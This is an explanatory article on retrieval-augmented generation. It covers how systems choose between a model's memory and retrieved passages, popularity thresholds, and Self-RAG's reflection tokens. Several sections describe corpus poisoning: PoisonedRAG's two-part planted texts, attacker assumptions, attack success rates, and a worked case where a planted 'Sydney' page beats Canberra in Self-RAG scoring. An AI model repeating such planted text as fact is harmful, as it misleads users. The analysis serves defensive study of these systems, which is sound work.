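# Routing trust in retrieved text by question type and time-sensitivity

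## The choice between a model's memory and a retrieved document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Chatbots that search the web work this way. The model can then answer from the passages or from what it absorbed in training, and the two sometimes disagree. One proposal is to choose between them by the type of question, trusting the retrieved text when the answer changes over time or the subject is obscure, and the model's memory when the answer is settled and widely known.

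*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) breaks the procedure into eight steps. Suppose a user asks, "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" An encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and does the same for every document in the collection. A program called the retriever then scores each document by how close its embedding is to the question's. This score measures similarity of meaning, not whether the document is true. The retriever returns the k closest documents, where k is a number the designer picks. The system joins these documents to the question and passes everything to the language model, which writes the answer.

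The fetched passages are the *context*. For the OpenAI question, the context might be a news story about the company's leadership. The model's *prior* is what it would answer from its weights alone (the numbers fixed by training). Papers also call this parametric knowledge or memory. A closed-book answer is one the model gives without any passages. Almost any model has a good prior for the capital of France, but none has a usable prior for today's NASDAQ price, because training ended before today.

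A *knowledge conflict* is a case where the context and the prior support different answers. Suppose a football club replaced its coach last week. The model's weights still hold the old name, but the club's website gives the new one. Now suppose instead that the club kept its coach, but a prankster changed the name on its encyclopaedia page. The model receives a similar passage with an unexpected name in both cases, but should follow it only in the first. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from conflicts between passages and conflicts between facts stored in the weights.

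If the prankster's edit is meant to change the system's answer, it is a small instance of *corpus poisoning*, which means planting documents in the collection so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried this by publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, according to Scientific American's interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take first place with a page of her own and failed. Germain guesses that she failed because several pages by then repeated his claim, including his BBC article calling it untrue.

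### Why neither fixed policy works

The simplest policy is always to follow the context. In May 2024 a search engine showed users advice to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran note in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Nobody had set out to deceive the search engine, but an attacker could do so just by getting a document into the search results.

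The opposite policy, always trusting the model's memory, fails on anything new. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and the version Wired used had training data only up to September 2024. Its reply began "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that the user had probably encountered misinformation. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

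Pham Van and Tran measured both failures on the same questions. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question the same but changes the facts supplied with it, which come from a database of linked facts rather than web prose. One version contains the correct answer, and another replaces it with a wrong one. A system gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 on correct contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that put memory first, Astute RAG and GenRead, avoided the heavy losses on wrong contexts but scored only 40 and 1 on correct ones. The model's memory was also unreliable. With no facts supplied, it answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly.

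The arithmetic behind this is short. Let π be the share of contexts that are correct in some deployment, and let S(1) and S(0) be a method's average scores on correct and on wrong contexts. If deployments differ only in π, any method that ignores π has the overall score

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

which is a straight line. Take a method that scores 70 on correct contexts and −65 on wrong ones, figures inside the ranges above. It averages 56.5 when nine contexts in ten are correct. Once the share falls below about 48%, it does worse than a system that declines every question. Pham Van and Tran prove that the best achievable score, for a designer who knows π, is a convex curve that no such line ever rises above. A fixed policy can touch the curve in one kind of deployment and fall well short of it in another.

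The size of the disagreement between a model's memory and a retrieved document does not show which one is wrong. AdaCAD, an earlier method, gives the context more weight the more it shifts the model's word probabilities. Pham Van and Tran tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on questions that the model had answered correctly closed-book, this time supplying a wrong context. The model answered 69.7% of them wrong with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% when it read the context without AdaCAD. The weight AdaCAD put on wrong contexts was almost identical whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). To choose between the two sources, a system needs evidence that helps distinguish which is right, and some estimate of how often the context is right.

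### The routing rule

The kind of question is one candidate for such evidence. If the correct answer is likely to have changed since training, the prior is suspect whatever the context contains. If the answer is fixed and thousands of training documents repeated it, a passage that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong than to be news. The routing rule follows from this:

- Send *volatile* questions, whose correct answers are expected to change, and *long-tail* questions, whose subjects appear rarely in training text, to the context.
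- Send *stable* questions, whose correct answers are not expected to change, to the prior, provided that the subject is well known.

| | Well-known subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer does not change** | "What is the capital of France?" Follow the prior. | "In what year did the railway station at Dombås, in Norway, open?" Follow the context. |
| **The answer changes** | "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" Follow the context. | "Who is the mayor of Dovre, in Norway?" Follow the context. |

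The upper right cell covers questions whose answers are stable but appear in few texts, such as the year in which a station opened. A model may well have little more than a guess at the answer, but a rule that looked only at volatility would still send the question to the model's memory. This is *misrouting*, sending a question to the source that is worse for it. Some questions fit no cell. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) distinguishes disputable facts, where the answer depends on one's viewpoint, from both static and changing ones.

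The rule relies on the context in three of its four cells, so it gives limited protection against planted text. It would probably have stopped the advice to put glue on pizza, since what belongs on a pizza is stable and well known. It would not have stopped the hot dog claim, because no model has a prior about competitive eating among technology journalists, and the rule would therefore rely on Germain's page. Germain draws nearly the same line in his advice to the public. He expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge such as Plato's main ideas, where a great many sources agree, but tells people to be wary of product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news, which are mostly topics on which the rule relies on retrieved text. The rule is also a fixed policy in Pham Van and Tran's sense, because it does not depend on π. On questions where it relies on the context, its score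 still falls linearly as the share of bad documents grows.

Models partly behave this way without a rule. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models that rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the context when their confidence is low, which matches the horizontal axis of the table. It also notes that small changes in passage order or prompt layout can reverse this choice. On the vertical axis, the evidence suggests that models do the opposite of what the table recommends. Augenstein's group built a set of questions about static, changing and disputable facts and supplied contexts that contradicted the models' memory. The contexts shifted the models' answers more on static facts than on facts that change regularly. How often a fact changes predicted the models' resistance to the context more consistently than the popularity of its subject did.

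The wording and number of retrieved passages also affect whether a model follows them, and an attacker can influence both. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two older experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. Other researchers later wrote fluent passages supporting the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in the documents that real searches return, so they may be less common in practice than in the laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary use, but it offers very little protection against someone who writes a conflicting document on purpose.

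### Three decisions that the literature often merges

Choosing between a model's memory and retrieved text is the last of three decisions that papers on RAG often treat as one. The system first decides whether to retrieve. If it does, it decides how many passages to retrieve and whether to search again after reading the first batch. If the retrieved text contradicts the model's memory, the system then decides which source to follow. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) similarly separates earlier systems that control, judge or repair retrieval from its own aim, which is to train the model to select a source when the context may be right, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant.

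The Maduro case was a failure of the first decision, whether to search. Live search costs money and adds delay, so the companies use automatic routing to decide which questions trigger a search, and they do not disclose how the routing works. According to CJR, ChatGPT's routing was inconsistent, and it searched one day but not another. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google handled the story that ChatGPT and Perplexity got wrong.

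A system that skips retrieval can only follow the model's prior, while one that retrieves must still choose between the prior and the retrieved text. A designer can therefore implement the "follow the prior" half of the routing rule either by skipping retrieval or by retrieving text and then overriding it. Skipping retrieval takes little compute and keeps planted text from reaching the model, but the system cannot detect that the two sources conflict. Retrieving and then overriding the text preserves that information, but it depends on the model to disregard what it has just read.

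The number of passages a system reads also affects its security. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the best-known type of attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Five planted texts can take every place in a system that reads five passages, but a system that reads twenty would still have fifteen others, which may not contain the correct answer.

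*Adaptive retrieval* means deciding, question by question, whether or how often to retrieve. Researchers built most such systems to save computation and keep irrelevant passages from spoiling good answers. The idea of using them as a defence came later. As late as 2024, *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues, described research on RAG as concerned mainly with accuracy and efficiency, with security largely unexplored. Attacks have multiplied since then. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), counted 42 papers whose main attack plants material in the collection, and only four whose main defence protects the collection itself. Most of the other defences, like a routing rule, act after the document has been planted.

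### What the attacker controls, and how to measure success

The usual attacker controls only some of the documents. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker picks target questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the question about OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker can add a few texts per question to the collection, by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website, but cannot read the rest of the collection or query the language model. In the harder setting, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot change the user's question, the retriever, the defence or the model. The attacker does know the target questions in advance. Xu and colleagues distinguish this case from attacks on whole families of future questions about a person or topic. Such attacks make up 31 of the 64 attack papers in their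 survey, but only two of the 56 defence papers address them.

A planted text must meet two conditions to work, which Zou and colleagues derive from the two halves of RAG. The retriever must select it, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. In their attack, they write a separate piece of text for each condition and join the two. A rule that has the model answer from its prior after retrieval does not affect the first condition and is meant to prevent the second.

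*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen false answer. Zou and colleagues reached an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, by planting five texts per targeted question in a collection of about 2.7 million. The models they used are now several generations old.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare because definitions of success vary. *Divide and Doubt* counts a success only if the attacker's answer appears in the response and the correct one does not, so a reply that mentions both Tim Cook and the real chief executive would not count. Arzanipour and colleagues' formal definition is much looser and treats an attack as successful once the retriever returns any planted document, whatever the model then writes. A system can also have a low ASR without being accurate. One that declines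 every question has an ASR of zero, and one that always answers from memory gives the attacker's answer only where its memory already contained it. ASR should therefore be reported with accuracy on the same kinds of question when nobody has tampered with the documents.

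## Retrieving only for obscure subjects: the popularity threshold

The half of the routing rule about obscure subjects comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022). They expected models to reproduce facts that people often discuss on the web and to miss most others. If so, a system could estimate from the question alone whether the model was likely to answer correctly, and search only when a correct answer was unlikely.

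### PopQA and page views

Standard question sets such as Natural Questions mostly concern popular subjects, so Mallen and colleagues built PopQA. Its questions, about 14,000 in total, come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the entry linking the film *Black* to its director, Sanjay Leela Bhansali, becomes "Who was the director of Black?" The questions cover 16 relations, including author, capital, occupation and place of birth.

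Popularity here means the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Page views stand in for how often the subject appeared in the training text. Counting those appearances takes a lot of computation, and nobody outside OpenAI could do it for GPT-3 because its training data were secret.

GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest of the ten models tested, answered about 35% of PopQA correctly without retrieved text. Its accuracy rose with the popularity of the subject (a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the logarithm of page views), while the correlation for the smallest GPT-Neo model was only about 0.1. Model size made little difference on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 6B got 15% of them right, and the much larger davinci-003 got 19%. Popularity mattered less for some relations than for others. For example, models could often guess the country of an obscure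 place but not the director of an obscure film.

Mallen and colleagues then gave each model the top paragraph that a retriever found in Wikipedia. With a retriever called Contriever, davinci-003 gained about 7 percentage points overall, but the passages also did damage:

| davinci-003 on PopQA | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 17% | 49% |

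In the 10% of cases where retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the passage contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% across all questions. Usually the passage was about the wrong subject. For the question about *Black*, Contriever returned a biography of a director called Noel Black, and GPT-3 changed its answer from Bhansali to "Noel Black". Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, while on popular ones the model's memory did as well or better. A perfect router would have scored 51%, the share of questions that the model answered correctly with retrieval, without it, or both ways.

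### How the threshold works

The method, which Mallen and colleagues call Adaptive Retrieval, has four steps:

1. For every question in a development set, record the subject's page views, whether the closed-book answer is right, and whether the answer with a passage is right.
2. Within each relation, try every possible threshold. Count the right answers the system would get by using the passage below the threshold and the prior at or above it.
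3. Keep the threshold with the highest count.
4. For a new question, look up the threshold for its relation and the subject's page views. Retrieve if the views fall below the threshold, and otherwise answer from memory.

In symbols, let vᵢ be the page views for question i. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the answer with a passage is right and 0 if not, and let Mᵢ be the same for the closed-book answer. The chosen threshold τ maximises

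Σ Rᵢ (over questions with vᵢ < τ) + Σ Mᵢ (over questions with vᵢ ≥ τ).

Take six invented questions about film directors, with a strong and a weak model that happen to do equally well when given a passage:

| Monthly page views | With a passage | Strong model, closed-book | Weak model, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 200 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 900 | right | wrong | wrong |
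| 4,000 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 20,000 | right | right | wrong |
| 90,000 | right | right | right |

Always retrieving gets four right. For the strong model, a threshold between 900 and 4,000 gets five right, two from passages and three from memory. For the weak model, no threshold gets more than four, so the rule does no better than always retrieving.

Mallen and colleagues chose popularity thresholds on 75% of PopQA, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Their best system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system without a threshold. It retrieved text with Contriever for subjects below the threshold and used GenRead for the others, a method in which GPT-3 writes a passage from memory before answering. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because at their best thresholds they used retrieval for almost every question.

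Retrieving only for obscure subjects saved more with larger models. With BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, davinci-003 needed passages for only 40% of questions. Passages make prompts longer, so 1,000 questions cost $2.80 with BM25 passages but $0.46 without them. At 40% retrieval, the average is about $1.40, half the price of always retrieving. On EntityQuestions, a set dominated by obscure subjects, the method cut costs by only 15%, with no loss of accuracy.

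The developer tunes these thresholds to a particular collection. Mallen and colleagues used an ordinary copy of Wikipedia, so the errors in the R column are accidental retrieval mistakes. If an attacker planted documents on popular subjects, passages would become less reliable and the best threshold would fall, but a system with a fixed threshold would keep retrieving for the same subjects.

### Why the rule collapsed with Llama-2 7B

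Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, repeated the procedure with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. The best threshold was 707,000 page views, which hardly any subject in PopQA reaches. The system therefore retrieved for 99.86% of the test questions, all but about five of some 3,570, and scored 36.81%.

A popularity threshold is useful only if, above some level of popularity, the model answers more accurately from its prior knowledge than from a retrieved passage. Llama-2's prior knowledge was too weak for that. Versions of the model that Labruna and colleagues trained to answer without retrieval scored about 21% on PopQA, and versions trained to use a passage every time scored about 36%. To overcome that average deficit of 15 points, accuracy without retrieval would have to rise very sharply with popularity, and the search for a threshold found almost no range where it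 was higher than accuracy with retrieval. A better retriever could have the same effect on a stronger model, because it would make answers from passages more accurate.

A weak prior is only part of the explanation. Labruna and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to output a marker whenever it needed a passage. It answered 16% to 18% of PopQA without one and got 62% to 63% of those questions right, while the versions that always read a passage got only 56% to 58% of the same questions right. Llama-2's memory was therefore the better source for these questions, but the page-view threshold did not identify them. One possible reason is that Labruna and colleagues report a single threshold for the whole set, whereas the original method used one for each relation. The practical loss was small. The better of their two self-selecting models scored 37.29%, half a point more than the popularity rule, and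 the other scored 35.30%.

### A famous company with a new chief executive

Results on PopQA could not show how well the threshold works for facts that change. None of the dataset's 16 relations concerns who holds an office, and most of them, such as a film's director or a person's mother, never change.

Suppose a developer adds a "chief executive" relation and tunes its threshold to 20,000 monthly views while the model's knowledge is current. Later, after OpenAI has appointed a new chief executive, a user asks, "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" If OpenAI's Wikipedia article draws 400,000 views a month, it exceeds the threshold, so the system skips the search. The model then gives the former chief executive's name, although news sites have the new one.

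The appointment itself would make things worse, because news coverage sends readers to Wikipedia and raises page views just as the model's remembered answer goes out of date. For a less famous company, the surge could lift the article over the threshold and switch the system from retrieval to memory when it most needs to search. Retuning on current answers would raise the threshold for a while, but the system would then also search when asked about companies whose chief executives had not changed.

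### Do page views still predict what models know?

Models now know far more about obscure subjects than GPT-3 did, but most still do worse on them than on popular ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, leaving out facts that change. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could complete the original Wikipedia passage, and as *recalled* if it could answer four differently worded questions about the fact, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones.

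In Calderon and colleagues' data, most of the gap between obscure and popular subjects arises because the model cannot recall facts it has stored. Mallen and colleagues had attributed failures on obscure subjects to facts that models never memorised. Letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 points on the obscure pages and 11.3 on the popular ones, so the right threshold for a model also depends on how long the developer lets it reason.

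The 2022 finding about model size has held up less well. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count across 93 open models. Larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects, but even one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably describe the work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding of near-complete encoding, since facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent by comparison. Li also found no significant improvement over time among open models of the same size. If that is right, a new 7-billion-parameter model may have much the same trouble with the popularity rule as Llama-2 did.

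Some evidence suggests that models are not always more accurate on popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of known facts about a subject that a model produced (recall) and the share of its claims that were correct (precision). From the least to the most popular of three groups of subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout barely changed. These figures are rough because each group had only 200 subjects. Precision is the measure that matters once a system relies on the model's prior knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama-3-8B was wrong on 48% of the sampled questions even in the most-viewed group.

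A signal can predict accuracy on average and still be too coarse for routing. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, trained classifiers to decide from page views whether Llama 3.1 8B should retrieve, using 500 questions from each of six datasets:

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Page-view classifier | Retrievals per 100 questions | Perfect router |
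|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 92 | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 100 | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 15 | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 84 | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 94 | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 96 | 16.4% |

The classifier beat the better fixed policy on one dataset, Natural Questions, by one question in 500. On TriviaQA it avoided 85% of retrievals with almost no loss of accuracy, but never retrieving would also have lost almost none. It mostly learned which fixed policy suited each dataset and had little success distinguishing between questions within a dataset.

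Part of the trouble is that page views measure the subject's popularity, whereas a model has to learn a particular fact about it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the people, places and things. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views did. It also predicted how strongly a model resisted a contradicting statement in its prompt. A router cannot use this count directly, because it would need to know the answer first.

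*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by checking the model's own draft. It first counts how often the names in the question appear in a training corpus of 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and retrieves if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, the system checks whether the names linked in each sentence ever occur near each other in the corpus. If they never do, it retrieves and has the model rewrite the sentence. With OLMo-2 models, whose training data are public, the system beat the best rival by 5 to 12 points on questions that require combining several facts. The same corpus also worked as a stand-in for the undisclosed data behind GPT-5-chat, with gains of 5.5 and 8.7 points. All these gains come from using both checks together. Results changed little when the first threshold was varied from a thousand to ten million, which suggests that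 the exact popularity cut-off was not the main source of the gains.

Neither check would catch the OpenAI error. The company's name is too common to trigger the first, and the outdated answer would pass the second because the former chief executive's name appears beside the company's throughout the training text.

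## Self-RAG: a model trained to decide when to retrieve and what to accept

A developer has to tune a popularity threshold outside the language model. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead trained the model itself to decide when to retrieve. They taught the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 to output special tokens while writing an answer. One kind of token triggers retrieval, and the others grade the retrieved passages and the model's own sentences.

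### The four kinds of token

| Token | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether to fetch passages before the next sentence | yes, no, or continue with the passage already fetched |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps to answer the question | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | How far the sentence follows from the passage | fully, partially, or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the whole response is helpful | 1 to 5 |

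The tokens are added to the model's vocabulary, so the model generates them just as it generates words. It can retrieve before every sentence or not at all. A sentence that contradicts its passage gets the lowest support value. The model gives a usefulness score once, at the end, and by definition this score ignores whether the response is true.

### How the model learned them

Labelling every training example by hand would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label a sample, with separate instructions for each kind of token. They checked 20 labels of each kind and agreed with 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels. They then trained a second copy of Llama-2 7B, the *critic*, to reproduce GPT-4's labels. On examples held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels and 93.5% of support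 labels, but only 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels.

The critic annotated about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses. Some were general requests, and others came from factual sets such as Natural Questions. The procedure for each pair was:

1. The critic predicts whether the response needs retrieval. If not, it adds only a usefulness score.
2. If so, the retriever fetches passages, using both the instruction and the finished response as its query.
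3. The critic goes through the response sentence by sentence. Where a sentence needs evidence, the critic labels each passage for relevance and support.
4. The program inserts a relevant passage that supports the sentence at least partially, preferring the one the retriever ranked highest. If no passage qualifies, it inserts a random one with its poor grades.

The *generator*, the model that answers users, learned from this annotated text by ordinary next-token prediction. The training loss excluded the inserted passages, so the generator learned to write responses and reflection tokens but not to imitate the documents. Once trained, the generator runs without the critic.

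### From a question to an answer

Before each sentence, the system compares the probabilities of two values of the retrieve token. It searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the designer can change without retraining. Asai and colleagues set it to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage retrieval.

After a search, the generator reads each passage separately and writes one candidate sentence for each. With the default weights, a candidate's score is

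P + 1.0 × s(relevance) + 1.0 × s(support) + 0.5 × s(usefulness).

P is the probability of the candidate sentence given the question, the passage and any earlier sentences. The other terms come from the token probabilities, after scaling so that the values of each token add up to 1:

- s(relevance) is the probability of "relevant".
- s(support) is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially".
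- s(usefulness) is an average in which the grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The system keeps the two best continuations after each sentence and returns the best complete response. A designer can also set it to discard any continuation that its retrieved passage does not support.

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" and the generator gives "yes" (retrieve) a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.5. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the system searches even though "no" was more likely. The retriever returns an article on Canberra and a history of Melbourne, where the federal parliament met until 1927.

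For the Canberra passage, let the support probabilities be 0.80 for fully, 0.15 for partially and 0.05 for not at all. The support score is 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875. Let the usefulness probabilities be 0.6 for grade 5, 0.2 for grade 4, and 0.1 each for grades 3 and 2. The usefulness score is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.65, and half of it counts. With invented values for the rest, the candidates compare as follows:

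| Passage | Candidate answer | P | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on Canberra | Canberra | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| History of Melbourne | Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.45 |

The system answers "Canberra". An ordinary RAG system would have put both passages into one prompt and left the model to sort them out.

### Results in 2023

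Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks. Their PopQA figures cover only the 1,399 questions whose subjects get fewer than 100 page views a month, so they can't be compared with results on the full set. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and PubHealth consists of public health claims that the model must judge true or false. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | PopQA, obscure subjects | TriviaQA | PubHealth |
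|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, closed-book | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, same training pairs but no tokens, with passages | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

The fairest comparison is with the Llama-2 model in the third row, which was trained on the same instructions and responses. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 6 to 9 percentage points. For ChatGPT, the effect of retrieval depended on the type of question. Passages helped it greatly on obscure subjects but made it worse on trivia, where its closed-book answers beat both versions of Self-RAG. These models are now several generations old, and a stronger prior would change the size of the gains and perhaps their direction.

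Asai and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by training reduced versions of the 7B model on 50,000 examples. One was trained on responses without any retrieved passages. Another was always given the top passage in training but had none of the critic's tokens. Both performed much worse than the full system. Making the full system always use the single top passage at inference also sharply lowered accuracy on PopQA, so part of the gain came from choosing among passages. According to the project page for *Self-RAG*, retrieving less often cut performance on PopQA by 40% in relative terms, but by only 2% on PubHealth.

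### A supported answer can be false

The support token records whether a sentence follows from a passage. GPT-4 labelled examples under instructions not to use outside knowledge about whether the sentence was true. The critic learned to copy those labels, and the generator learned from the critic.

In the earlier question about Australia, suppose an attacker has planted a page stating that the capital is Sydney, and the generator writes "Sydney" from it. P might be only 0.60, because the generator's parameters favour Canberra. Relevance and support might both be 0.98, because the page is on the subject and states the answer outright, and usefulness might again be 0.65. The total is 0.60 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.325 = 2.885, which narrowly beats the 2.85 for Canberra. Doubling the weight on support would widen the lead from 0.035 to 0.14. Asai and colleagues found that raising this weight made citations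 more accurate on a set of long-form questions, but an accurate citation of a false page still gives the reader a false answer. Discarding unsupported candidates would not remove "Sydney" either, because the planted page fully supports it.

The model's prior knowledge has little chance to correct this, because once the system retrieves, every candidate answer is generated from a passage and none is closed-book. The model's memory can still affect P and the token probabilities, but Self-RAG seems to rely on it less than other models do. Asai and colleagues took questions from PopQA and TriviaQA that each model had answered correctly, and checked whether the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. It was missing for 15% to 20% of the comparison models' correct answers, which presumably came from memory, but for only 2% of Self-RAG 7B's. This reliance on the passages is useful in a system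 that must cite its sources, but it is a weakness when those sources are false.

The tokens can also be wrong about support itself. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It marked the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported, and human reviewers rejected both labels. In a small sample, though, the reviewers found that the tokens mostly matched their own assessments.

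Checking whether the retrieved passage supports each sentence catches some outdated facts that the model learned in training. In a biography of the banker Rory Tapner, Self-RAG wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010. The retrieved passage included his departure in 2015, and the model marked its sentence as contradicting the passage. If the passage had been a profile from 2012, the same outdated sentence would probably have counted as supported. Self-RAG's default collection was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was five years old when the results appeared.

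Corrective RAG (CRAG), a related design, grades the retrieved documents before the model writes anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the system searches the web if no document is graded "correct". CRAG therefore falls back on more retrieved text, whereas under the routing rule the system would sometimes fall back on the model's memory.

### What the retrieve token measures

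For the retrieve token, GPT-4 was instructed to judge whether web documents would help produce a better response. In the worked examples, the answer was "no" for a short story, a personal recollection and the area of a circle, and "yes" for health tips and cellular respiration. It was also "yes" for "What is the capital of France?", with the explanation that the fact is widely known but documents can still help. The routing rule would send that question to the prior instead.

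The label mainly separates requests for facts from requests that need none. It does not depend on how soon the answer will change, or on whether Llama-2 already knows it. The published labelling example most related to time is in the instructions for rating usefulness. A response naming Boris Johnson as the British prime minister from 2019 to 2022 gets 2 out of 5 for a question about 2023. The explanation given is that the response is factually correct but does not answer the question. The example does not include an instruction to search when the officeholder may have changed.

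Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tested the token on 1,271 questions that all required retrieval. Of these, 242 concerned recent news or fast-changing facts, and the rest mostly concerned obscure subjects. They removed any question that GPT-4 could even partly answer from memory, so an ideal system would have searched every time. Self-RAG 7B did so at only one of the four settings:

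| Threshold δ | Questions with retrieval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 6.0% |
| None (search only when the model outputs the token itself) | 0.4% | 6.0% |

The ratio for almost every question therefore lay between 0.25 and 0.75. With Asai and colleagues' default threshold of 0.2, Self-RAG would have searched for all of them, but when left to choose for itself it searched for almost none. The combined figures do not show whether it recognised changing facts better than obscure ones, but at a rate of 0.4% it can hardly have recognised either. A low threshold gives the right decision on these questions, though so would always retrieving.

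Zhang and colleagues also prompted five ordinary models to judge whether they needed to retrieve. The models identified the need more often for new events than for obscure subjects. Adding today's date to the prompt, which may help a model detect that its knowledge is old, raised the average share of questions with retrieval from 65.8% to 72.4%, but lowered it for GPT-3.5 from 49.3% to 36.7%. Adding both the date and examples of questions that do and do not need a search raised the average to 80.6%.

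A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of Self-RAG on changing facts or misleading passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares ordinary RAG with six more elaborate systems under attack, but does not include Self-RAG. Researchers still use Self-RAG as a baseline, as in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which includes the 7B version in a comparison on completing facts about obscure subjects.

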